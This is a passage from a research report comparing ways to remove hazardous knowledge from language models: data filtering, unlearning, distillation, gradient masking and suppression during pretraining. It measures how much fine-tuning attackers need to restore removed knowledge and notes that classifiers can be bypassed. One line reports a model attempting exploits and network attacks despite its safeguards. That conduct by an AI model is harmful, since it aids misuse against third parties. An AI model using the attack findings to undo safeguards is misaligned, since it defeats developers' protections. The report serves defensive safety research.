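The best-tested combination is filtering with circuit breaking, which also helped against prompts containing solved questions. Only one experiment has tested refusal training after token filtering. This training can protect honest users from false answers even in an open-weight model, because they have no wish to remove the refusals.

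Refusals are less dependable against people who want to misuse a model. In the government tests that NIST describes, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. A developer who relies on refusal training should test whether the model declines such work, particularly in long tasks where no single step looks alarming.

Access controls also have known weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues expect input classifiers to make prompt attacks succeed much less often but not to stop them all, and Rathi and Radford point out that attackers have found easy ways past them. Still, putting a filtered model behind a classifier is better than using either alone. A prompt that gets past the classifier reaches a model with little hazardous knowledge, and an attacker who wants to supply that knowledge has to get a suspicious document past the same classifier.

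On a closed model, the ability to read hazardous text can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep dual-use knowledge out of the weights and store it in a separate database, which the model could access only when serving a trusted user, such as a vetted virologist. The developer could then correct or withdraw the database without retraining the model. Circuit breaking would prevent this use because it stops the model from using such text for anyone. But O'Brien and colleagues applied it through LoRA adapters, which the developer could leave out of the copy that serves approved users.

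## Methods that combine unlearning with pretraining

Researchers have tried three designs that fall between pretraining data filtering and unlearning a finished model. Like unlearning, all three teach the model to do badly on an unwanted subject, but they also require training on a lot of ordinary text.

| Design | When it acts | How it treats the unwanted subject | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
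| Distillation after unlearning | After pretraining | The developer unlearns it, then trains a damaged copy of the model to imitate the result | 2 billion parameters |
| Gradient masking | During pretraining | Text on the subject changes only reserved weights, which the developer later deletes | 5 billion |
| Suppression during pretraining | During pretraining | The developer filters the subject out and regularly trains the model against some of the removed text | 1.03 billion |

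### Distillation after unlearning

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to copy the output probabilities of another, the teacher. When Lee, Foote and colleagues used a teacher that had never trained on Korean, a student that started with random weights later learned Korean as slowly as the teacher did. Developers don't have such a teacher, so the researchers repeated the experiment with ordinary unlearned models as teachers.

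The experiments used the same Korean and arithmetic tasks, with teachers made by gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it processes forget text. Each teacher was then distilled into a student of the same design, using the original pretraining text.

The student models relearned the unwanted knowledge much more slowly than their teachers, and some relearned it almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The results depended on which unlearning method was used on the teacher. In arithmetic, the teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the problems it was meant to still solve and 6.8% on those it was meant to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning than the MaxEnt teacher's student.

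#### Damaging the model instead of starting again

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore designed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which has three steps:

1. Apply an unlearning method to the trained model. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage every weight in the copy.
3. Train the damaged copy on the teacher's outputs until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on retain text, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

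The formula for the damage is

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where θ stands for the weights, N is a set of random weights of the kind used to start training, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0 the copy is undamaged, and with α = 1 and β = 1 it is an untrained model. The value of β made little difference, and simply shrinking the weights (β = 0) could also work. Raising α made the model harder to restore but lengthened the repair.

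In the Korean experiment, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the amount of repair training. In the arithmetic experiment, the damage helped noticeably only when α was at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, used 60% to 80% as much compute as that retraining, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimisation, two methods built to resist relearning, lost much of their effect under the same attacks.

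UNDO saves less compute than the reported figure suggests, because Lee, Foote and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. If the steps process equal amounts of text, UNDO needs 80% to 107% of the compute for retraining, rather than 60% to 80%. The figure also excludes the original pretraining run, so UNDO can save compute only for a developer who already has an unfiltered model and would otherwise retrain it. A developer who hasn't started training would use less compute by filtering.

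#### Weaker results on hazardous knowledge

Of the three designs, only UNDO has a published result on WMDP. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied it to Google's open-weight model Gemma-2-2B after unlearning with MaxEnt or RMU. They attacked the resulting models with several mixtures of data and formats and recorded the best attack against each method. UNDO made both kinds of unlearning more resistant in biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had shown in smaller experiments.

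The researchers suspect that they trained the damaged model too little. They had 300 million tokens for the repair, or 0.015% of the two trillion on which Google trained the model. That was enough only for light damage:

| α | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 (used for WMDP) | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 (used for Korean and arithmetic) | 25% |

At α = 0.6, repairing the small models took 35% of their pretraining text for Korean and 20% for arithmetic. The same shares of Gemma-2-2B's pretraining text would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, well over a thousand times what the researchers used. Their explanation that the repair was too short is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that a longer one would restore the lead.

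#### Whether this differs from filtering

Some researchers regard distillation after unlearning as an indirect form of filtering. An RMU model behaves roughly normally on harmless text and produces noise on text that resembles the forget set. A student trained to copy it learns nothing useful from the hazardous passages, much as if a classifier had removed them. A developer could train that classifier on the same few labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on a set equal in size to only about 0.05% of the documents in their pretraining corpus, so UNDO isn't the only method that needs few labels.

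The two approaches do differ when the developer distils from a model that still has the knowledge. Suppose a company has two laboratories and the location of one is secret. A filter removes every sentence that gives the secret location but keeps a harmless one that gives the location of the other laboratory. When the teacher predicts the city in that sentence, it may also give the secret city a high probability, and the student learns to match the probabilities of both cities. Unlearning the secret before distillation could prevent this. The problem doesn't arise in ordinary pretraining on filtered text, where the model learns only from the text.

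Unlearning first also lets the developer test the teacher, and try again if it isn't good enough, before paying for the long training run. Data filtering doesn't allow this. But even if the teacher behaves well, the student isn't guaranteed to resist attack, so the developer would still have to test the student.

Distillation after unlearning is most attractive to a company that already distils its large models into smaller, cheaper ones, because it only has to add an unlearning step, which costs little. The experiments didn't test this case directly, since every student was the same size as its teacher.

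### Gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues let the model train on the unwanted subject but confine what it learns to weights they can delete. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of every layer. In the model trained on Wikipedia, this was one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 64 of the 4,096 units in the MLP block. How the model trains on a piece of text depends on its label:

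| Label | Reserved weights while the model processes the text | Weights that the training step changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | On | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently identified as another subject | Off | All other weights |
| No label | On | All weights |

During training, the developer switches off the reserved weights for some of the harmless text so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

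SGTM is a form of *gradient routing*, which controls which weights each piece of text can change. An earlier form of gradient routing blocked the training signal partway through the network, which also disturbed the updates to other weights. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update. It was the best of the gradient-routing variants that Shilov and colleagues tried on Wikipedia.

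#### Why missed documents do less harm

If a filter misses a page of biology, the model trains on it as on any other page. Under SGTM, the missed page is unlabelled, so it could in principle change any weight. But the labelled pages have already made the reserved weights specialise in biology, so these weights contribute much of the model's prediction of the missed page. Training on that page therefore mainly changes the reserved weights, an effect researchers call *absorption*. When the developer deletes them, the model loses most of what it learned from the page.

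Shilov and colleagues checked the explanation in their model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the unwanted subject. They turned off all masking and measured how strongly each story would change each group of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish stories would mainly change the reserved weights, and English stories would mainly change the other weights. But Spanish stories would still change the other weights fairly strongly, so the size of the updates doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish stayed in them.

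They also measured how much knowledge escaped deletion:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is 0.7% of the unlabeled tokens, a ratio called leakage, which would be 100% by definition for a filter. In the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

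#### Resistance and cost

In the Wikipedia experiment, the attacker had to train the SGTM model on 92 million biology tokens before it matched an unprotected one. This is seven times as many as after RMU, but about as many as with either the narrow or the broad biology filter.

SGTM's advantage was a better balance between losing biology and keeping other subjects. After deletion, an ordinary model could have matched the SGTM model on biology with 99% less compute, a slightly larger penalty than with either filter. The penalty on medicine, chemistry and earth science was 38%, about midway between those of the narrow and broad filters. SGTM also made training on general knowledge 6% less efficient according to the main text, or 5% according to the detailed analysis, whereas both filters made it more efficient.

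A model that is worse at everything might also relearn biology more slowly. To control for this, Shilov and colleagues attacked filtered models from earlier in training, when they were no better at general knowledge than the finished SGTM model. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to undo as the narrow filter, but its biology loss fell faster at the start of the attack, which suggests that SGTM removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

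The developer could also keep the undeleted model for approved users, such as biologists. With the settings above, that version is poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%, because so few weights could learn the subject. Reserving more units and masking fewer weights cut this penalty to 30%, but also made removal less thorough, lowering the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

#### Larger models and several subjects

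Shilov and colleagues' largest model had only 254 million parameters. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to models with 50 million to 5 billion. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP block. The output of a block is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + sum of mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the block's input, E_core is the ordinary MLP, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on virology always trains the virology module and changes the shared weights only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. With four modules, one training run can yield 16 versions of a model, from one with no sensitive subjects to one with all four.

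The main test used 800-million-parameter models and real papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, with the programming language Lisp as a fourth subject. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. For comparison, the researchers applied MaxEnt to an already trained model, and fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

A simpler method did about as well as GRAM when every document had a correct label. It uses ordinary filtering to train the model on general text alone, then adds an optional LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject. A developer with good labels therefore has little reason to use GRAM, which is more complex. The adapters did work less well when several were on at once, while GRAM's modules could be combined freely.

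GRAM had a clearer advantage when half of the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. On the removed subjects, this share was 60% for GRAM and 85% for both filtering and the adapters. Much of the skill needed to predict a virology paper is general language ability, which every model keeps, so 60% does not necessarily mean poor removal.

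GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering as the models grew, and both methods removed more of the unwanted knowledge from larger models. This is evidence that gradient routing isn't limited to tiny models. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because the researchers trained each model of 2 billion parameters or more only once. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model also gave an anomalous result on the virology knowledge it was supposed to keep, which the researchers attribute to that model's settings.

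The evidence on resistance is also limited. The attack used about half a million tokens per subject at every model size, far fewer than the 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment. Larger models were trained on more text, so the attack was smaller relative to their training data. Some of the increase in resistance with model size is therefore expected from the design of the test.

### Suppression during pretraining

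Casper and colleagues suggested in August 2026 that methods for resisting tampering might work better if developers ran them during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi tested a simple form of this idea in *DETER*. They began with the document filter described earlier, which removes the most medical fifth of the training text, and used the most medical quarter of the removed text as a forget set. The model trains normally on the filtered text, but after every 50 steps it takes one step of gradient ascent on the forget set:

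θ_new = Update(θ, gradient of L_GA, learning rate c · η)

L_GA is the gradient-ascent loss, η is the current pretraining learning rate, and c sets the suppression strength. Glarou and Jaggi used c = 5, or 3 for their largest model. Adding one extra step for every 50 increases compute by about 2%, though the method needs roughly a third to a half more memory for weights and training records.

Much of that memory holds a second set of running averages of past gradients, kept by the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. They also tested a single shared set in a model of 224 million parameters. Compared with the unfiltered model, loss on medical papers, the suppression target, was 25.2 higher with shared averages and 8.1 higher with separate ones. Despite the higher loss, the model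 with shared averages took less fine-tuning to restore. Its loss on biology abstracts was also 54.1 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 2.0 for separate averages.

The table shows how many tokens of medical papers from PubMed it took for each model to match an unfiltered one. The last two columns give the loss on correct answers to biology questions before the attack, relative to the unfiltered model.

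| Parameters | Tokens to parity, filtering alone | Tokens to parity, with suppression | Biology loss, filtering alone | Biology loss, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | +0.49 | +1.01 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | +0.30 | +0.73 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | +0.44 | +0.59 |

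At the largest size, suppression multiplied the tokens needed by about 20, while RMU applied to the same filtered model multiplied them by only 1.5. Suppression also damaged biology performance least at this size, although the gentler setting of c probably contributed. The suppressed model gave each token of a correct biology answer about 55% of the unfiltered model's probability, compared with 64% for filtering alone. Performance on general text fell very little at any size.

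The protection is still tiny in absolute terms. Under the assumptions used earlier for other attacks, an attack of 2.09 million tokens on a model this size would take less than 40 seconds on one H100 and cost about four cents. The 2.09 million figure also can't be compared with the 92 million tokens for SGTM, because doing well on the PubMed test partly depends on learning how medical papers are written.

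Medical questions are a better test of knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models well past parity, and the suppressed models remained worse at medical questions than the models with document filtering alone. Suppression therefore delayed the recovery of medical knowledge, but the suppressed models ended up about level with models whose filter had removed individual medical tokens. Nobody has yet published a test of suppression combined with token filtering.

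#### When to start

Glarou and Jaggi also started suppression later, with more frequent steps so that the total stayed the same. They adjusted the strength of suppression to keep the damage to general text about equal.

| Parameters | Start of suppression | Tokens to parity, compared with filtering | Biology loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | At the beginning | 3.1 times | +1.01 |
| 113 million | 60% of the way through | 3.7 times | +1.18 |
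| 224 million | At the beginning | 4.1 times | +0.73 |
| 224 million | 60% of the way through | 6.8 times | +0.96 |
| 521 million | At the beginning | 13.5 times | +0.70 |
| 521 million | 60% of the way through | 16.0 times | +1.02 |

Starting suppression late in training gave more resistance at every model size, but it also did more harm to biology. In the 521-million-parameter model, starting at the beginning of training kept about 85% of the late start's resistance and reduced the biology loss by almost a third. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model has to learn to distinguish medicine from related subjects before suppression can be selective, and that larger models may learn this earlier in training.

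#### The same loss during and after pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi tried gradient ascent, which tends to severely damage finished models, both during and after pretraining. In both cases they used models of 521 million parameters and the same filter and forget set. For the finished model, they replaced the ordinary training steps with a retain term that kept its predictions on other text close to the original ones.

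| Treatment of the filtered model | General loss | Loss on medical papers before the attack | Tokens to parity, compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.02 | +0.23 | 1.00 times |
| Gradient ascent after pretraining | +0.05 | +0.47 | 1.06 times |
| RMU after pretraining | +0.04 | +3.28 | 1.40 times |
| Gradient ascent during pretraining | +0.04 | +11.10 | 13.53 times |

Gradient ascent had a far larger effect during pretraining than after it, for about the same damage to general text. The important difference seems to be that ordinary training continues between the suppression steps and repairs the damage they do to other subjects. A retain term is meant to do the same for a finished model, but it worked much less well here. Starting early can't fully explain the larger effect, since starting 60% of the way through pretraining gave even more resistance.

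The choice of loss still matters. Glarou and Jaggi compared gradient ascent with six alternatives in models of 113 million parameters, including one that stops once a token is no more probable than a random guess and several that specify what the model should predict instead. Gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general ability. Its loss has no lower limit, which makes it so destructive after training, but this may be less of a problem when ordinary training keeps correcting the model. Most of the evidence for this ranking comes from one small model size and a single run of each attack.

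The source of the extra resistance is less clear. The suppressed and filtered models trained on the same filtered text, so the difference can't come from documents that only one of them missed. Suppression may have cancelled medical knowledge that the model was picking up from the remaining text, or it may have left the weights in a state from which the model learns medicine slowly. The distinction matters because Rosati and colleagues gave O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model the same apparent tamper resistance as the strongly filtered one just by rewriting its weights. They conclude that safety measures in pretraining may add little or no resistance of their own.

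That conclusion may be too broad for filtering, because a model can't recall specific facts it never learned. It is a more serious challenge to suppression, because the main evidence for suppression is slow relearning. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the attacker's best learning rate and warm-up period, but they didn't try rewriting the weights. They also used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and pretrained each model only once. Suppression's advantage over filtering rose from 3 times to 20 over a ninefold increase in model size, but it isn't known whether that growth would continue in larger models or hold against an attacker who rewrites the weights first.

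## Compute, data access and the choice of what to study

Researchers have published far more on unlearning than on filtering, even though filtering took more fine-tuning to undo wherever they compared the two directly. In their literature review, O'Brien and colleagues cite 16 papers on methods for unlearning harmful capabilities, but only three recent open studies of how pretraining filters affect safety. Rathi and Radford call filtering "mostly neglected" as a way of shaping what a model can do, although there is a long line of work on filtering out toxic text. A filtering experiment requires pretraining at least one model and usually two. The compute this takes is a good explanation for the shortage of large filtered models, but a weaker one for the shortage of small ones.

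### The cost of a pretraining run

The formula used earlier for the compute an attack needs, 6 × parameters × tokens, also gives the compute needed for pretraining. The estimates below assume that training runs at 40% of a chip's peak speed. That peak is 989 × 10¹² operations a second for an H100 and about 310 × 10¹² for the older A100.

| Model | Training tokens | Operations | H100-hours | Time on four A100s |
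|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters (O'Brien and colleagues) | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 16,000 | 17 months |
| 1.8 billion (Rathi and Radford) | 36 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 270 | 9 days |
| 1.03 billion (*DETER*) | 21 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 90 | 3 days |

The first estimate is within 3% of the 15,632 H100-hours that O'Brien and colleagues report, or about five days on 128 chips. Their chips ran at 56% of peak speed, but the software saved memory by repeating some calculations, which helped raise the factor in the formula from 6 to 8.32, so the chips did useful work at about 41% of peak. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models on eight H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, so each model would have taken about a day and a half to train. The largest model in *DETER* would have taken about two and a half days on the five A100s that its researchers used.

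Unlearning takes almost no compute by comparison. Suppose a researcher applies RMU to a model with 7 billion parameters for 500 batches, the most that Li and colleagues tried, with a generous 10,000 tokens per batch. The factor in the formula rises to 8 because a frozen copy of the model must also process the text. The run takes 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 12 minutes on one H100. Real runs are less efficient, but a single machine would be enough even if this one took several hours.

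The difference grows with the number of runs. *BLADE* compares eight unlearning methods on three sizes of forget set, with five random seeds for each, so one table of results for a one-billion-parameter model took 120 runs. Pretraining 120 models of that size would take nearly 11,000 H100-hours, even with only 20 tokens per parameter. This helps explain why filtering studies often do only one run per filter.

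O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000. Their released models required four pretraining runs of 500 billion tokens and eight annealing runs of 50 billion, equal to about 4.4 complete runs of 550 billion tokens each. A complete run therefore cost at most about $110,000, and less if the contract also paid for runs they didn't release. The smallest useful experiment compares one filtered model with one unfiltered model, which requires two complete runs.

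### What academic researchers can use

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time, and some of the better equipped could use four for weeks. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for renting chips in the cloud. Between 70% and 80% used their chips for work such as fine-tuning, running finished models and training small ones. Only 17% reported pretraining experiments, all on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

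Unlearning fits easily within these resources. Training a pair of one-billion-parameter models would take about six days on four A100s, which is feasible for many of the respondents. A pair of 1.8-billion-parameter models would take 18 days, and a pair of 6.9-billion-parameter models would take almost three years.

Khandelwal and colleagues also timed training steps on real hardware and estimated how long complete runs would take. They found that academics could pretrain more than academics commonly assume. With better software settings, four A100s could reproduce Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in 18 days, using about a third of the original run's chip time. Pythia 6.9B, whose design O'Brien and colleagues copied, would take 77 days on eight A100s or 32 days on eight H100s.

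The survey is small and more than two years old, and it spread through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so the percentages are rough. Researchers with more resources also report shortages of compute. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the models passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, and used the remaining compute to compare filters. Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining, later said the research groups EleutherAI and Geodesic Research had wanted to study how filtering scales but didn't have enough compute.

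The choice of test largely determines how much compute a study needs. Rathi and Radford write that they lacked the resources to train models large enough to give a signal on dangerous capabilities. Their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak to show an effect even on medical exam questions. A researcher who wants results on WMDP therefore has to pretrain a model with several billion parameters or download one that is already trained, which is free but too late for filtering the pretraining data.

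### Papers that called filtering impractical

Some unlearning papers dismissed filtering in their introductions. Deeb and Roger wrote in 2024 that filtering the data and repeating pretraining was "impractical given the size of the pretraining datasets". A year later, Lee, Foote and colleagues wrote that "precisely auditing and filtering data at the required scale remains impractical".

These statements combine two objections, one to sorting the data and one to retraining the model. Later experiments largely resolved the first. O'Brien and colleagues sorted more than 400 million documents with a pipeline that added less than 1% to the training compute. Their filter also removed a lot of harmless biology, but its effects still lasted longer under fine-tuning than those of circuit breaking.

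The second objection depends on who is choosing. Someone with a finished model would have to pay for another pretraining run to filter its data. A developer about to train a model will pay for that run anyway, so the only added drawbacks are the cost of the filter and any loss of useful knowledge. Deeb and Roger's statement is therefore fair for most academics, who work on models that somebody else trained, but it is a poor guide for the companies that train them.

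Lee, Foote and colleagues objected mainly to labelling. Their most thorough method, which distils an unlearned model into a randomly initialised one, takes about as much compute as pretraining. They avoided the labelling problem in their experiments by choosing subjects such as Korean, which they could leave out by not using the Korean dataset.

### Explanations other than compute

Many researchers can't filter the data behind the models they study because the developers haven't released it. Hu and colleagues give this as one reason why retraining is hard. Researchers therefore can't make a filtered version of an existing model such as Llama. They can still filter an open collection of text and train a new model on it, as Rathi and Radford did with the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu.

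Some unlearning papers address a problem that filtering can't solve. *BLADE* begins with European data protection law, which lets people demand the deletion of their data, and notes that new requests arrive throughout a model's life. Lu and colleagues cite the same law and a similar one in California. Filtering pretraining data can't remove data in response to a request that arrives after training. The papers' stated aims are direct evidence for this explanation, which makes part of the imbalance reasonable. But deletion requests don't explain why researchers would prefer unlearning for hazardous biology, which a developer can identify in advance.

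Ready-made benchmarks also make unlearning easier to study. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) calls TOFU and WMDP standard unlearning datasets. *ICCU* (2026), which presents another unlearning method, notes that WMDP requires no preparatory fine-tuning, so researchers can apply a method directly to a downloaded model. Five of the seven methods that *BLADE* is compared with come from OpenUnlearning, a toolkit that also supplies datasets and tests. Filtering has no comparable standard tools. These papers show that the unlearning benchmarks are convenient and widely used, but they don't show that researchers would have studied filtering if the benchmarks didn't exist.

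Another possible reason is that a new loss function is easy to publish. It gives a paper a clear contribution, and the researcher can adjust it until it beats earlier methods on a shared benchmark. Filtering leaves less to invent, and a filtering paper may show only that a simple method works. This is conjecture, and testing it would require data on rejected submissions as well as published papers.

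Khandelwal and colleagues describe a related example from computer vision. Researchers first credited the success of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to its loss function, but controlled experiments three years later showed that the loss deserved less credit. Khandelwal and colleagues blame such delays partly on the cost of pretraining, which leads many groups to avoid controlled experiments. If they are right, limited compute and the appeal of new losses reinforce each other.

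Publication counts also exclude companies' unpublished work. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic data filtering for safety, so the imbalance is probably larger in published research than in practice.

### What unlearning papers compare themselves with

A new unlearning method can look good simply because its paper compares it only with other unlearning methods. The table below covers ten papers from 2025 and 2026, all discussed earlier, that compare at least two ways of suppressing or removing knowledge or harmful behaviour. They are *BLADE*, *DETER* and the papers by Che, Dang, Dorna, Fan, Lee and Foote, Lu, Sasaki and Xiao, each with colleagues. The numbers in the table are minimums.

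| Comparison or test | Papers that include it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or "I don't know" training | Dang, Dorna, Fan, Sasaki | 4 |
| A model pretrained without the subject | Lee and Foote, *DETER* | 2 |
| A reference model that repeats only the fine-tuning | Dorna, Lu, *BLADE* | 3 |
| A relearning attack | Che, Dorna, Fan, Xiao, Lee and Foote, Lu, *DETER* | 7 |

This report cited several of these papers earlier for their attacks, so the share with a relearning attack is probably higher than in the field as a whole. The low number of refusal baselines is more informative, because refusal training takes little compute and developers already use it. Dorna and colleagues tested an "I don't know" method in OpenUnlearning, but *BLADE*, which uses the same toolkit, has no refusal method among its seven baselines.

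None of the ten papers combines refusal training with a model pretrained without the subject. One reason is that filtering studies often stop at a base model, which has been pretrained but not taught to act as a chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues skipped that training because their question-answering tests didn't need it. Rathi and Radford did teach filtered chat models to refuse, but only to see whether filtering made refusals harder to teach. They didn't measure how well refusals and filters withstand the same attack.

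Some papers argue against refusal training instead of testing it. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment training, which includes refusal training, is inherently vulnerable to attack because it is shallow, and presents unlearning as the more thorough solution. But Łucki and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on ten harmless examples undid most of the effect of both refusal training and unlearning, so that argument doesn't justify leaving refusal training out. Fang and colleagues also define success as matching a retrained model, although one of their two benchmarks, WMDP, has no such model.

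Researchers also tend to take their baselines from earlier unlearning papers. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), which tests computer-generated forget sets, uses RMU, circuit breaking and ELM because previous studies found that they balanced forgetting and general ability well. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) uses RMU and SimNPO to represent the two main families of methods, and tests each with and without the addition it proposes. These baselines suit the papers' narrow questions, but they can't show whether the best unlearning method is better than a simpler safeguard.

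### Cheaper ways to make the comparison

Researchers no longer have to pretrain a model to compare unlearning with filtering. O'Brien and colleagues released 18 versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model: one is unfiltered, five use different combinations of filters, six use circuit breaking, four were saved before annealing, and two were trained on false biology. A researcher can apply a new unlearning method to the unfiltered model, then attack the result and a filtered version in the same way. If each attack takes about 10 H100-hours and the researcher tries five learning rates on both models, the comparison takes about 100 H100-hours, whereas pretraining the two models took more than 31,000.

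Researchers could also use the released models to fill the gap in the comparison with refusal fine-tuning. They would have to train the filtered and unfiltered models as chatbots on the same conversations, then teach the unfiltered one to refuse. Rathi and Radford's chat training used a single pass through 460,000 examples, which takes far less compute than pretraining.

These twin models have limits as a standard test. They cover one subject and one model size, so a method that does well on them might do worse on another family of models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they are less capable than other open models of similar size. The unfiltered model knows only a modest amount of hazardous biology, which leaves little room to measure differences between methods. As a precaution, the researchers also withheld the documents their filters removed, which makes it harder for others to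 study the filters' mistakes.

Training small models from scratch gives researchers more control. They can change the filter, repeat a run with another random seed or stop training at any point. By the formula above, Lee, Foote and colleagues' 100-million-parameter model, trained on 2 billion tokens, would take less than one H100-hour. Rathi and Radford's main experiment used 24 models, one for each combination of six model sizes and four kinds of training data, including unfiltered data. Together, these would take about 1,600 H100-hours, a tenth of the time needed for one of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Preparing the filters and searching for good training settings would add to these totals.

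Small models often score close to chance on the usual tests because they have learned too little, so *DETER* measures the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right answers. This measure detects smaller changes, but it doesn't show whether a model could help someone carry out a task. Trends across small models also may not continue in larger ones.

Proxy subjects such as medicine, Korean and arithmetic make small experiments possible because even a small model can learn something about them. Even so, Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on the relevant tests when trained on ordinary web pages, so the researchers switched to educational pages, which contain more biology and medicine.

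Proxies that are easier to study may resemble real hazards less. Korean uses a different script from English, so a perfect filter is easy to build, whereas hazardous virology shares most of its vocabulary with vaccine research. Proxies also tend to make up much more of the training data than real hazards do. The filter in *DETER* removed a fifth of all tokens to suppress medicine, while one of O'Brien and colleagues' more selective filters removed less than 1% of pretraining documents. An attacker may need more text to restore a subject that made up a fifth of the data than to restore a narrow hazardous topic. Proxy experiments are therefore better for finding out which of two methods is stronger than for estimating how much protection either would give against a real hazard.
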